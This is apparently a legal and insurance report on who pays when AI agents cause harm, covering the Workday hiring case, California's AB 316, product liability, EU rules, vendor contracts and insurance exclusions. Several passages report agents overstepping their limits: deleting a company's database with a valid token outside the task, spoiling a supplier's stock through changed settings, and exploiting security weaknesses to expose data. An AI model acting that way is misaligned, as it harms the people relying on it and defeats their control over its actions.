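The leading American case on responsibility for automated decisions concerns a company that supplied the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening platform. He says they rejected him every time, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

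Federal employment discrimination statutes apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argues that Workday, the company, was an agent in this legal sense. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed that theory to proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She explained that an outside company can be liable if employers have delegated to it a function that is traditionally theirs, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and did more than apply criteria the employers had set. It made no difference that software did this work instead of a person.

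Lin tested Workday's position by supposing that a vendor sold employers a tool that it knew would screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and that the employers did not know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that apparently nobody would be liable unless the vendor counted as an agent.

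In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) defends the theory under general agency law. The hardest element to establish is control, because a principal must have the right to control its agent and Workday's customers cannot see how the software ranks people. Chang argues that the right is enough even if nobody uses it, and that employers have this right because they can switch features off, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. On this view, a company that supplies only a database, with no scoring, is not an agent.

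Chang's distinction suggests that a company whose agent chooses which applicants to reject is more exposed to liability than a cloud host that only stores the applications. But this theory of liability comes from the words "any agent" in the discrimination statutes, so someone whose database an agent has deleted cannot use it. It also makes a vendor liable only for its own part in a hiring decision, and does not make a deployer vicariously liable for software.

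The case has grown much larger since 2024, but the court has not decided whether Workday discriminated. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which allege that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to join the age claim. Workday said its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

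In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination statute does not allow applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have agreed with that reading, HR Dive notes, but neither binds a court in California. Lin did not accept the argument, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal early. Workday also asked the court to dismiss parts of Mobley's third amended complaint, and the court later denied most of that request, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

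On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse to certify the wider classes and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In filings summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence the software scored or ranked the overwhelming majority of them. It also says that applicants described the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had. Lin will hear Workday's arguments on 9 March 2027. They illustrate how a claim can get past the question of who is responsible and still fail on causation, if nobody can show that the software acted on a particular application.

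Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* lists another lawsuit over a similar tool, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, which challenges how an AI system profiled job applicants. Like Mobley's, that complaint is about software that assesses people, and it will not determine who pays when an agent deletes files or sends money.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 now stops defendants in any of these claims from blaming the harm on the AI's autonomy. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

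The law is narrow. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*, an analysis of the bill, starts from California's existing rule that everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. AB 316 does not change that rule. Even so, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet opposed the bill, while the state's federation of labour unions supported it.

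The argument the statute forbids will be hard to separate from the one it allows. Anysphere could not tell a California court that Cursor deleted the database by itself, but it could argue that no careful agent builder would have foreseen the deletion, using much the same evidence about how the agent behaved. A court could exclude the first argument and hear the second, but a jury might notice little difference between them. The statute helps claimants most when a defendant's only remaining argument is the agent's independence.

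### Defective products in American courts

A claimant who cannot prove carelessness may be able to prove a defect instead. The claimant must show that the defendant sold a product in the course of business, that it was defective, and that the defect injured the claimant or damaged the claimant's property. The rules are mostly state law and vary from state to state.

The first step, showing that something is a product, is difficult with software. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, another summary that courts often follow, defines a product as tangible personal property, but extends the term to other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court applied that definition to an algorithm that New Jersey judges used to help decide whom to release before trial. The court held that the algorithm was not a product, partly because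 it supplied information and recommendations, and partly because nobody distributed it commercially.

By contrast, a federal court in Florida allowed product claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death after long conversations with a companion chatbot. The ruling covered claims about defects in the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. Abungu cites the decision as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat AI systems as products, although it came at an early stage and no jury had heard the evidence.

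The Florida court's distinction favours people harmed by agents, because a tool call that deletes a storage volume is hard to describe as the expression of an idea. Vendors can still argue that an agent sold as a monthly online subscription is a service, which traditional product liability law does not cover.

Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. This test suits simple failures, such as an agent deleting a folder it was told to rename. It is less suited to failures deep inside a company's systems, because ordinary people have no expectations about them. The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits, and many states require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design. For a coding agent, the alternative might be a version that requires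 a person to confirm destructive requests before it sends them. The builder would probably answer that frequent confirmations slow the product down and that users learn to approve them without reading.

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning about a foreseeable risk. The claimant has to show that a better warning would have changed what happened. A deployer that had read about agents deleting databases and still gave its agent broad access has a weak claim. A third party, such as the driver at the rental counter, has a different problem, because the warning would have gone only to the deployer.

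Both tests are much more like negligence than the phrase "strict liability" suggests, since a court has to ask what a sensible designer could have done. The rule on financial loss also applies to product claims, which cover injury and damage to other property. In most states, a customer whose product only failed to work or lost them money has to rely on contract law.

### The European Union's new directive

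The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it, reaches it through the cloud or subscribes to it as a service. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product. The directive also treats the company that develops an AI system as its manufacturer. It does not cover information as such, or free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for defects in that software.

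The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market, or first enter service there, after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). A 1985 directive still governs older products. The new rules also treat a substantially modified product as new from the date of the change, even if the change is a software update. A vendor that gives a 2025 agent a new model and new powers in 2027 may therefore bring it under the new rules.

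#### Who is liable, and for which losses

The agent builder is liable as the manufacturer of the product. The model developer can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if its model was defective and made the whole product defective. The injured person can then claim from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and any representative the manufacturer has appointed in the EU are also liable. A deployer is usually not one of the liable parties, but it becomes one if it builds its own agent, puts its own name on someone else's or substantially modifies one. An airline that offers an assistant under its own brand could therefore be liable as a manufacturer.

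Only human beings can claim compensation, and only for certain losses:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

The last category clearly brings agents within the directive's scope. If a household agent erases ten years of family photographs while tidying a laptop, the owner can claim the cost of recovering them. If a free backup exists, the owner may have no material loss to claim for. A freelance photographer who keeps client work among the same files cannot claim for that work, because the directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes.

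The directive does not allow claims for purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. PocketOS, the rental businesses, the buyer of the $5,000 laptop and an applicant in Mobley's position could therefore recover nothing under it. They would have to use contract law or any other rules their country has.

#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and how any ability to keep learning affects it. A manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe by adding a long list of warnings. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour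 causes.

That statement is hard to reconcile with one of the defences. A manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control could not have revealed the defect. A model developer might say that no existing test would have revealed what its model did. The claimant could reply that everyone knew the model might do something unexpected, and that the defect was the absence of a limit on what it could reach when it did. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

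Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose that defence if the defect came from software they still control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. This exception will cover most agents that run on a vendor's servers. Manufacturers also cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. A cap like Anysphere's, of $100 or six months' fees, would not limit what the owner of the photographs could claim.

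#### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its data. The court can then presume facts that the claimant cannot prove directly.

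| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective | The agent builder withholds the trace |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective | The law required the agent to keep logs and it could not |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective | Told to rename photographs, the agent erases them |
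| The product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the damage | The agent lacks a check on deletions, and files disappear |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Only the model's inner workings could explain what happened |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last presumption is the most important for AI agents, because it applies even if the defendant has disclosed everything. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of the relevant complexity. Under the preamble, a claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make the proof difficult. An unexplained loss is not enough, however, because the claimant must still show that a defect, or its role in the damage, was likely.

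#### National law and the withdrawn companion directive

Member states had to pass laws giving effect to the directive by 9 December 2026. An EU directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so if a country is late, the injured person cannot sue the agent builder under the directive's text. A court there must still read its existing law in line with the directive as far as it can. A claimant therefore needs to find the national statute first and check the date from which it applies.

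In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Unlike the product rules, it would have covered companies that use AI as well as those that make it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. To get compensation from a careless deployer in the EU, a person therefore has to prove fault and causation under national law, without the presumptions that would help in a claim against the agent's manufacturer.

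## Dividing the loss between the companies involved

One accident can make several companies liable, for negligence or for a defective product. A court first decides how much each owes the injured party. The companies' contracts with one another may then change who bears the loss.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI agent with access to a supplier's warehouse system to order fresh food. While rearranging a delivery, the agent raises the temperature in a cold store and spoils $3 million of the supplier's stock. The chain, as deployer, had let the agent change settings when it only needed to read them. The agent builder had promised that a person would have to confirm any such change, but the confirmation step failed. The supplier's night staff ignored an alarm. Because the supplier lost physical goods, the rule against recovering purely financial loss does not bar its claim.

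### Shares of fault

American courts usually divide such a loss by comparative fault. The American Law Institute, which publishes the restatements, calls adoption of this method nearly universal. The judge or jury assigns a percentage of fault to each responsible party and to the claimant. Suppose the records are complete and the court assigns 50% to the deployer, 30% to the agent builder and 20% to the supplier. If the supplier has paid the full $3 million loss, it bears $0.6 million and can recover the other $2.4 million.

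Courts set those percentages by considering how careless each party was, what it knew about the risk and how directly its conduct led to the harm. They have no formula, so another jury might put the builder's share at 15% or 40%. In this case, each percentage point is worth $30,000.

The claimant's own share of the fault can matter even more. In many states, a claimant who was mostly to blame recovers nothing. In a handful, any fault defeats a negligence claim, so the supplier could lose its whole case because of the ignored alarm.

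Courts need percentages only for harm they cannot divide by cause. Under an older restatement rule, described by Schachtman Law, a court separates the damages if the harms are distinct or if it has a reasonable basis for working out what each cause contributed. If the supplier's own faulty freezer had ruined the stock in a second cold store that night, the deployer and the builder would owe nothing for that stock. A log showing which settings the agent changed would help the court separate the two losses.

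### When one company pays for another

Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the full $2.4 million from either the deployer or the builder. Under several liability, each owes only its own share. The difference matters most when one of them cannot pay. The American Law Institute distinguishes five approaches, and the table shows the result of each in this example if the builder is insolvent.

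| Approach | Rule | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | Each defendant owes everything the claimant can recover | $2.4 million |
| Several | Each defendant owes its own share | $1.5 million |
| Joint and several with reallocation | The court spreads the missing share over the remaining parties, including the claimant | About $2.14 million |
| Threshold | A defendant owes everything only if its share is large enough | $2.4 million or $1.5 million |
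| By type of damages | Liability is joint for some losses, usually economic ones, and several for others | Usually $2.4 million |

According to the American Tort Reform Association's *Joint and Several Liability*, a Texas defendant pays only its own share unless it was 50% or more responsible, but the statute says "greater than 50 percent". A deployer found exactly 50% responsible would therefore owe $1.5 million, while one found 51% responsible could be liable for the whole loss. Texas defendants can also name an absent company as responsible without making it a party to the case, so a deployer can blame a builder or model developer that the supplier has not sued.

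A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually claim the excess from the others, a right called contribution. Statutes govern contribution in most states, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018). In the example, the deployer pays the supplier $2.4 million, claims $0.9 million from the builder and is left with a loss of $1.5 million, which insurance may or may not cover. Georgia courts, however, make each defendant liable only for its own share, with no right of contribution, according to White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability*.

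The deployer can generally claim contribution from the builder only if the builder was itself liable to the supplier. The deployer therefore has to prove the builder's carelessness, or the defect in its product, much as the supplier would have. If the supplier lost only money, the builder might have owed it no duty in negligence, and would then have no liability to share with the deployer.

In many states, a defendant that settles with the claimant in good faith no longer has to contribute to what the other defendants owe. If the builder settled early for $300,000, the deployer could still owe $2.1 million and have nobody to share it with. Other states subtract the settling company's full share of the loss rather than the amount it paid, which would leave the deployer owing $1.5 million.

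### What the vendors' terms change

Commercial contracts can change this division in four main ways. A disclaimer removes promises about how well the product works. An exclusion bars claims for a kind of loss, such as lost profits. A liability cap limits the total a company can owe, and an indemnity makes one company cover another's loss, including any sum the other company has to pay an outsider.

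The table compares the standard business terms of one model developer and two agent builders: Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* and Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026). Cognition makes the coding agent Devin. A large customer may have negotiated different terms.

| | Anthropic | Anysphere | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None; "as is" | The product will substantially match its documentation | None; "as is" |
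| Cap | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments from the previous 12 months | Payments from the previous 12 months |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | None stated |
| Lost data | Excluded as a consequential loss | Excluded, direct or indirect | Excluded |
| Outside claims the vendor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
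| Outside claims the customer covers | Its inputs; use that breaks certain rules | Infringing data; use that breaks the agreement | Those and others, including claims based on its negligence |
| Disputes (US customers) | Arbitration, California law | Texas courts, Texas law | Arbitration, New York law |

All three vendors indemnify businesses against outsiders' claims of copyright or patent infringement, but none promises to cover harm such as spoiled food, a deleted database or a wrongly rejected job applicant. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) finds the same gap in technology contracts generally. The law firm adds that these contracts usually exclude the losses an agent is most likely to cause, including lost revenue and deleted data, and that such losses can easily exceed the liability cap, which is based on subscription fees.

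A customer could argue that Anysphere broke its promise about its documentation if the documentation described a safeguard that did not work, as Jer Crane alleged after the PocketOS deletion. The exclusion for lost data would still apply to that claim. Proof of gross negligence would remove the cap on Anysphere's liability but not the exclusion, because the exception for gross negligence appears only in the clause on the cap. The business agreement still has a higher cap than the company's ordinary online terms. A customer paying $200 a month could recover up to $2,400 instead of $1,200.

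Like the online terms, the business agreement makes the customer bear the risks of automatic code execution. The cloud host Vercel applies a similar rule to agents in general. Customers agree to be legally bound by the actions of its AI features, within their settings, and of any outside agent they give access to. Vercel explains in its *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) that it cannot determine afterwards which actions a customer knew about.

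Indemnities can also shift losses from the model developer to the agent builder. Under OpenAI's agreement of May 2025, a customer that built an application on its models had to cover third-party claims related to that application. A newer agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online terms.

### Who is bound, and what statute overrides

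The supplier accepted none of these terms, so where liability is joint, it can sue the builder for the full $2.4 million, whatever cap the builder agreed with the deployer. An indemnity lets the company that pays the supplier recover the money from another company. It does not reduce the supplier's claim, and it is worth little if the other company is insolvent.

A contract can sometimes protect a company that did not sign it. Anysphere's contract extends its liability cap and exclusions to companies in its corporate group, naming SpaceXAI as one of them, but gives outside companies no right to enforce the agreement. A model developer within the group could therefore use the cap to limit a customer's claim, while Anthropic, whose model ran the PocketOS agent, would have trouble doing so. Vercel's cap covers more companies, including its technology suppliers, although a court would have to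 decide whether those suppliers could enforce it.

Statute overrides some contract terms even between the companies that signed them. Clifford Chance's examples are terms on liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and on some duties under data protection, employment and consumer law. In England, many standard terms limiting liability for other losses must also pass a reasonableness test. The EU's product liability directive overrides caps on what a manufacturer owes an injured person, but it leaves how the liable companies share the compensation largely to national law.

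American courts also refuse to enforce some limits. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms for American customers, does not let a contract excuse fraud or wilful injury. The state's Supreme Court held in 2025 that this ban applies to caps as well as complete exclusions. New York courts will not let a company limit its damages for gross negligence to a nominal sum, which could help a Cognition customer even though Cognition's terms list no exceptions. But courts will usually enforce a cap against a business that alleges only ordinary negligence.

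### What the builder's fault is worth to the deployer

Suppose the deployer in the cold-store case paid the builder $200,000 over the previous year, and their contract caps the builder's liability at that amount. The deployer has paid the supplier $2.4 million and wants to recover the builder's share.

| | No cap on the contribution claim | $200,000 cap applies |
|---|---|---|
| Records prove the builder's fault | Deployer bears $1.5 million | Deployer bears $2.2 million |
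| Missing records leave it unproved | Deployer bears $2.4 million | Deployer bears $2.4 million |
| Value of the record to the deployer | $0.9 million | $0.2 million |

These figures leave out legal costs. If the deployer needed experts to show why the confirmation step failed, it could easily spend most of $200,000 proving it, so under the cap even a perfect record might not be worth using.

The bottom row also assumes that the supplier's share stays at 20% when the builder drops out. A court might instead divide the loss between the deployer and the supplier in their original ratio of five to two. The supplier could then recover only about $2.14 million, and the record would be worth about $640,000 to the deployer without the cap and nothing with it.

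In a state with only several liability, the cap hardly matters. The deployer never pays the builder's $0.9 million share, because the supplier must collect it directly from the builder, and the supplier never agreed to a cap. Proof of the builder's fault would reduce the judgment against the deployer from $2.4 million to $1.5 million, and the cap would not reduce the record's value to the deployer.

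Where contribution is available, the cap's wording and local law determine whether it limits the claim. Anysphere caps liability "under this Agreement". A deployer could argue that the builder's duty to contribute comes from a statute and from the harm the builder did to the supplier, and so does not arise under the agreement. Anthropic's cap covers damages "arising out of or related to" its terms, including for negligence and product liability. Cognition's covers any claim connected with the agreement. These two caps are more likely to cover a contribution claim, though a deployer could still reply that contribution divides a debt owed to someone else and is not a claim for the deployer's own damages.

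The deployer could recover less than the cap. If the court treats the deployer's payment to the supplier as a consequential loss, the exclusion may bar the claim entirely, leaving the deployer to bear the whole $2.4 million despite its records.

Cognition's indemnity also puts the deployer at risk, because it requires customers to cover Cognition's losses from outsiders' claims based on the customer's negligence. The supplier's claim is partly based on the deployer's negligence, so a builder with this clause could pay $0.9 million in contribution and then demand it back from the deployer. But many American courts will not make a customer pay for the vendor's own negligence unless the contract makes that intention very clear, and the deployer could reasonably argue that this clause does not.

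The caps in all three sets of terms also protect the customer. If the supplier collected $2.4 million from the builder, the builder would seek $1.5 million from the deployer, and the deployer could reply that its liability is capped at $200,000. Because Anthropic and Anysphere both exclude indemnities from their caps, the builder would then try to frame its demand as an indemnity claim, for instance by alleging that the deployer had broken the agreement. Under joint liability with a mutual cap, the supplier's choice of whom to sue could therefore decide who bears most of the loss.

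Time limits and arbitration clauses also complicate the deployer's claim against the builder. Anysphere's customers must bring state-law claims within two years of the event. If a supplier sues the deployer late in that period, the deadline could pass before the deployer has paid anything. A deployer should therefore bring the builder into the supplier's lawsuit early, or get a written extension. If its contract with the builder requires arbitration, the deployer may have to defend itself in court and then pursue the builder before an arbitrator, who could divide the fault differently from the court.

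### Terms a deployer can negotiate

A small customer buying a subscription online will rarely get the vendor to change its standard terms. Clifford Chance thinks negotiation is realistic for expensive or custom-built systems, or where the customer already has a large account with the vendor. It expects standard terms to improve, as they did for earlier cloud software. It advises customers to work out the worst loss each agent could cause before deciding how much protection they need. If the vendor won't change its terms, customers can limit what the agent can do or require a person to approve its most serious actions.

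A deployer that could face a claim like the supplier's should first ask for a separate, higher cap on losses to outsiders, based on the possible damage rather than the subscription fee. In the example, a cap of $0.9 million would be enough. The deployer could also ask for a sentence preserving each company's right to contribution, to avoid an argument over what "under this Agreement" means. The exclusions need to change too, so that sums paid to an outsider and the cost of restoring data count as direct losses. Otherwise they may bar claims that the higher cap is meant to cover.

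An indemnity for harm the agent does outside its configured permissions would be even better for the deployer, who would not have to prove that the builder was careless. Vendors will resist, since they don't control how customers configure their agents. A more modest request is that each company cover outsiders' claims only to the extent that its own fault caused them. That would also remove the danger in Cognition's clause. The contract could also turn the safeguards in the builder's sales material into promises, start the time limit for contribution claims when the deployer pays, and let the deployer bring the builder into an outsider's lawsuit.

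Access to the vendor's logs deserves as much attention as the cap, because a deployer that cannot prove the builder's fault gains nothing from raising the cap from $200,000 to $900,000. Clifford Chance says older contracts often lack rights to logs, decision traces and the vendor's cooperation in an investigation. Some vendors already provide part of this. Vercel gives customers activity logs, and under OpenAI's *Service Terms* administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to see logs of their staff's use. Neither arrangement is a promise to preserve everything relevant after an accident.

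A general right to "customer data" may be too narrow. Anysphere's agreement, for example, puts technical logs about the customer's use in a separate category, which the company may use internally but the customer has no express right to obtain. A better clause would name the records: the full trace of the run, the instructions and model version in use, the tool calls with their responses, and any changes the vendor made to the product around that time. It would also require the vendor to stop routine deletion as soon as the deployer reports an incident, hand over copies within a fixed number of days, and provide someone who can explain the records.

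Those duties should also survive the end of the contract. Anysphere lets customers download their data for 30 days after termination and deletes it on day 31, except for what the law requires it to keep. A deployer that cancels the day after an accident could lose part of its evidence before it hears from the supplier's lawyers.

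## Finding the insurance policy that pays

The supermarket chain in the cold-store case has paid the supplier $2.4 million and recovered $200,000 from the agent builder, leaving it with a $2.2 million loss. It probably holds several insurance policies. Each pays for a particular kind of event, and few mention AI. The chain has to match its loss to one of those events and then check that no exclusion applies.

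### Five policies and what triggers them

The insurer Chubb tells risk managers that one AI incident may trigger several policies. The table lists the usual trigger for five policies that a deployer is likely to hold, though policy wording differs between insurers.

| Policy | Usual trigger | Agent loss that fits | Agent loss that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A security event, such as unauthorized access | An intruder tricks the agent into releasing customer data | The agent deletes records with a valid credential |
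| Professional or technology errors and omissions (E&O) | A claim over negligent work for customers | A rental business sues PocketOS over lost bookings | The cold-store supplier sues the chain, which did no work for it |
| General liability | Accidental injury or damage to tangible property | The agent spoils the supplier's food | The agent deletes data |
| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | A claim over how directors ran the company | Shareholders sue the board for failing to control its agents | The supplier sues the company itself |
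| Crime | Theft or fraud | A fraudster's false invoice persuades the agent to pay | The agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake |

General liability insurance suits the cold-store loss best, because the supplier lost physical goods in an accident. It would have covered little of PocketOS's loss, because standard American policies do not count electronic data as tangible property. The supplier may also have insured its own stock. According to the insurance broker Gallagher, property policies still mostly don't mention AI, and insurers would probably treat damage by an AI-run machine as ordinary physical damage. In that case, the supplier's insurer would pay first and could then try to recover the money from the chain.

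E&O insurance covers mistakes in the policyholder's work for its customers. In *What does autonomous AI change for insurance?*, written for the insurer CFC, Carmichael (2026) points out that agents can also create liability to people who never bought anything from the policyholder. PocketOS would have a better chance of being covered under an E&O policy than the supermarket chain, because the rental businesses were its customers.

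Directors and officers (D&O) insurance usually becomes relevant later, when investors or regulators ask what the directors knew. *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, suggests that D&O and cyber policies may cover claims that a company overstated its AI's abilities. An employer facing a claim like Derek Mobley's, over software that rejects job applicants, would normally claim under a separate employment practices policy.

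Crime insurance pays only when a dishonest person causes the loss. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million after criminals impersonated its executives on video calls and persuaded an employee to transfer the money. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects the two sides in such a claim to dispute whether the transfer was voluntary or fraudulent. If a fraudster deceives an AI agent instead, the insurer may also refuse to pay because the policy covers only the deception of an employee.

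General liability policies usually cover accidents that happen during the policy year, whenever the claim arrives. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains that D&O and E&O policies typically cover claims made during the policy year, sometimes only if the conduct happened after a set date. If an agent gives a customer bad advice in 2026 and the customer sues in 2027, the 2027 E&O policy applies, including any AI exclusion the insurer added at renewal. By contrast, an exclusion added to the chain's general liability policy after the night of the accident would not affect the claim.

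### No attacker and no break-in

*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report published by Claims Journal, describes a loss that looks like a data breach but lacks the intruder that cyber policies usually assume. A company gives an agent access to its network to fix security weaknesses, and the agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurance firm Armilla, told Reuters that some agent losses will "absolutely" fall within cyber policies. The harder cases, he said, have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorized use of a credential.

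PocketOS is one of those harder cases because its agent used a valid token for something outside its task. A claim would depend on whether the policy defines unauthorized access by what the system allowed or by what the policyholder meant to allow. PocketOS would need to prove what limits it had set, and the project's written rules would be better evidence than its founder's memory.

A company in this position should also look for "system failure" cover, which some cyber policies include for accidental outages that involve no attack. PocketOS suffered an outage, but the policy may limit this cover to certain causes, such as an employee's error, and an agent is not an employee.

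Cyber policies commonly exclude damage to physical property, so the supermarket chain's cyber insurer could refuse to pay for the food even if a hacker had taken over the agent.

### Silent coverage

Silent coverage is insurance that neither names AI losses nor excludes them. If an agent's mistake meets such a policy's usual conditions for a claim, the insurer has to pay, even if it never considered AI when it set the premium. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimates, in a study reported by Rosanes, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may lie in conventional policies. AIUC sells insurance for agents, so it benefits if companies worry about their existing cover. But the estimate is plausible, because policies written specifically for AI are new and few companies have one.

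Insurers faced a similar problem with computer attacks, which property and liability policies once did not mention. Gallagher credits the NotPetya malware attack of 2017 with forcing the industry to respond. Insurers added exclusions to property and liability policies, and the market for separate cyber policies grew. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes AI coverage as following the same path, but faster and with less agreement among insurers. It warns that an insurer can remove coverage for AI losses without adding an explicit AI exclusion, for example by narrowing a definition. A policyholder that checks only the list of exclusions at renewal could miss the change.

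### The general liability exclusions of January 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts standard forms that many American insurers use. Three of its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association for independent insurance agents, describes their scope:

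- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury from the same kind of policy.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate insurance for products and completed work, so it matters more to an agent builder than to a deployer.

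CG 35 08, in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative artificial intelligence. It defines the term as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video or code.

That definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was doing when the harm occurred. The agent in the cold-store case changed a temperature setting and wrote nothing that anyone relied on. But if it runs on a language model, it can write text and code, so under CG 40 47, which uses the same definition, the insurer would say that the damage arose out of generative AI. The chain might argue that the exclusion applies only to AI "outputs", as the broker Gallagher summarizes it, but ISO's definition and exclusion contain no such limit. Gallagher's *What construction companies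 should know* warns that the exclusion may apply even if AI is only one of the causes. In that case, the supplier's ignored alarm would not bring the loss back within the policy.

The chain's best reply is that courts generally interpret an unclear exclusion against the insurer that wrote it. The chain could argue that the food spoiled because someone had given the agent the wrong permission, which is an ordinary management error. That argument might work in some states, but a court would have to ignore the most obvious description of what happened.

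If the insurer had used CG 40 48 instead, the chain would still have cover for the food. A deployer therefore needs to know which form is attached to its policy, and hearing from a broker that the policy has "the AI exclusion" is not enough.

Many insurers have asked to exclude AI losses, but it is less clear how many policies now exclude them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests by April 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the insurers that asked. An insurer that gets approval can still choose not to use the exclusion. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Joe Lam, who helped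 write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will hesitate because customers may prefer a competitor without the exclusion.

### Berkley's absolute exclusion

The insurer Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for its D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies (fiduciary insurance covers people who manage employee benefit plans). National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes its central phrase, "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The exclusion applies to use by any person or company, not just the policyholder. According to Insurance Journal, it also applies to a policyholder's own AI policies and procedures, its breach of any legal duty about AI, and its failure to notice that someone else's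 content came from AI.

Because the exclusion applies to "alleged" use of AI, the insurer could refuse a claim that merely accuses the policyholder of using it. The exclusion also isn't limited to generative systems. If shareholders accused the supermarket chain's directors of giving agents too much access, a D&O policy with this wording would probably pay nothing, even though D&O insurance exists to cover directors' supervision of the company. An E&O policy with the same wording might not cover PocketOS if a rental business sued over the deletion.

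### What cyber insurers are doing instead

Cyber insurers, by contrast, are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Reuters spoke to eight insurance executives, as well as analysts, in August 2026. Serene Davis, who heads cyber insurance at QBE, said that losses remain covered if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

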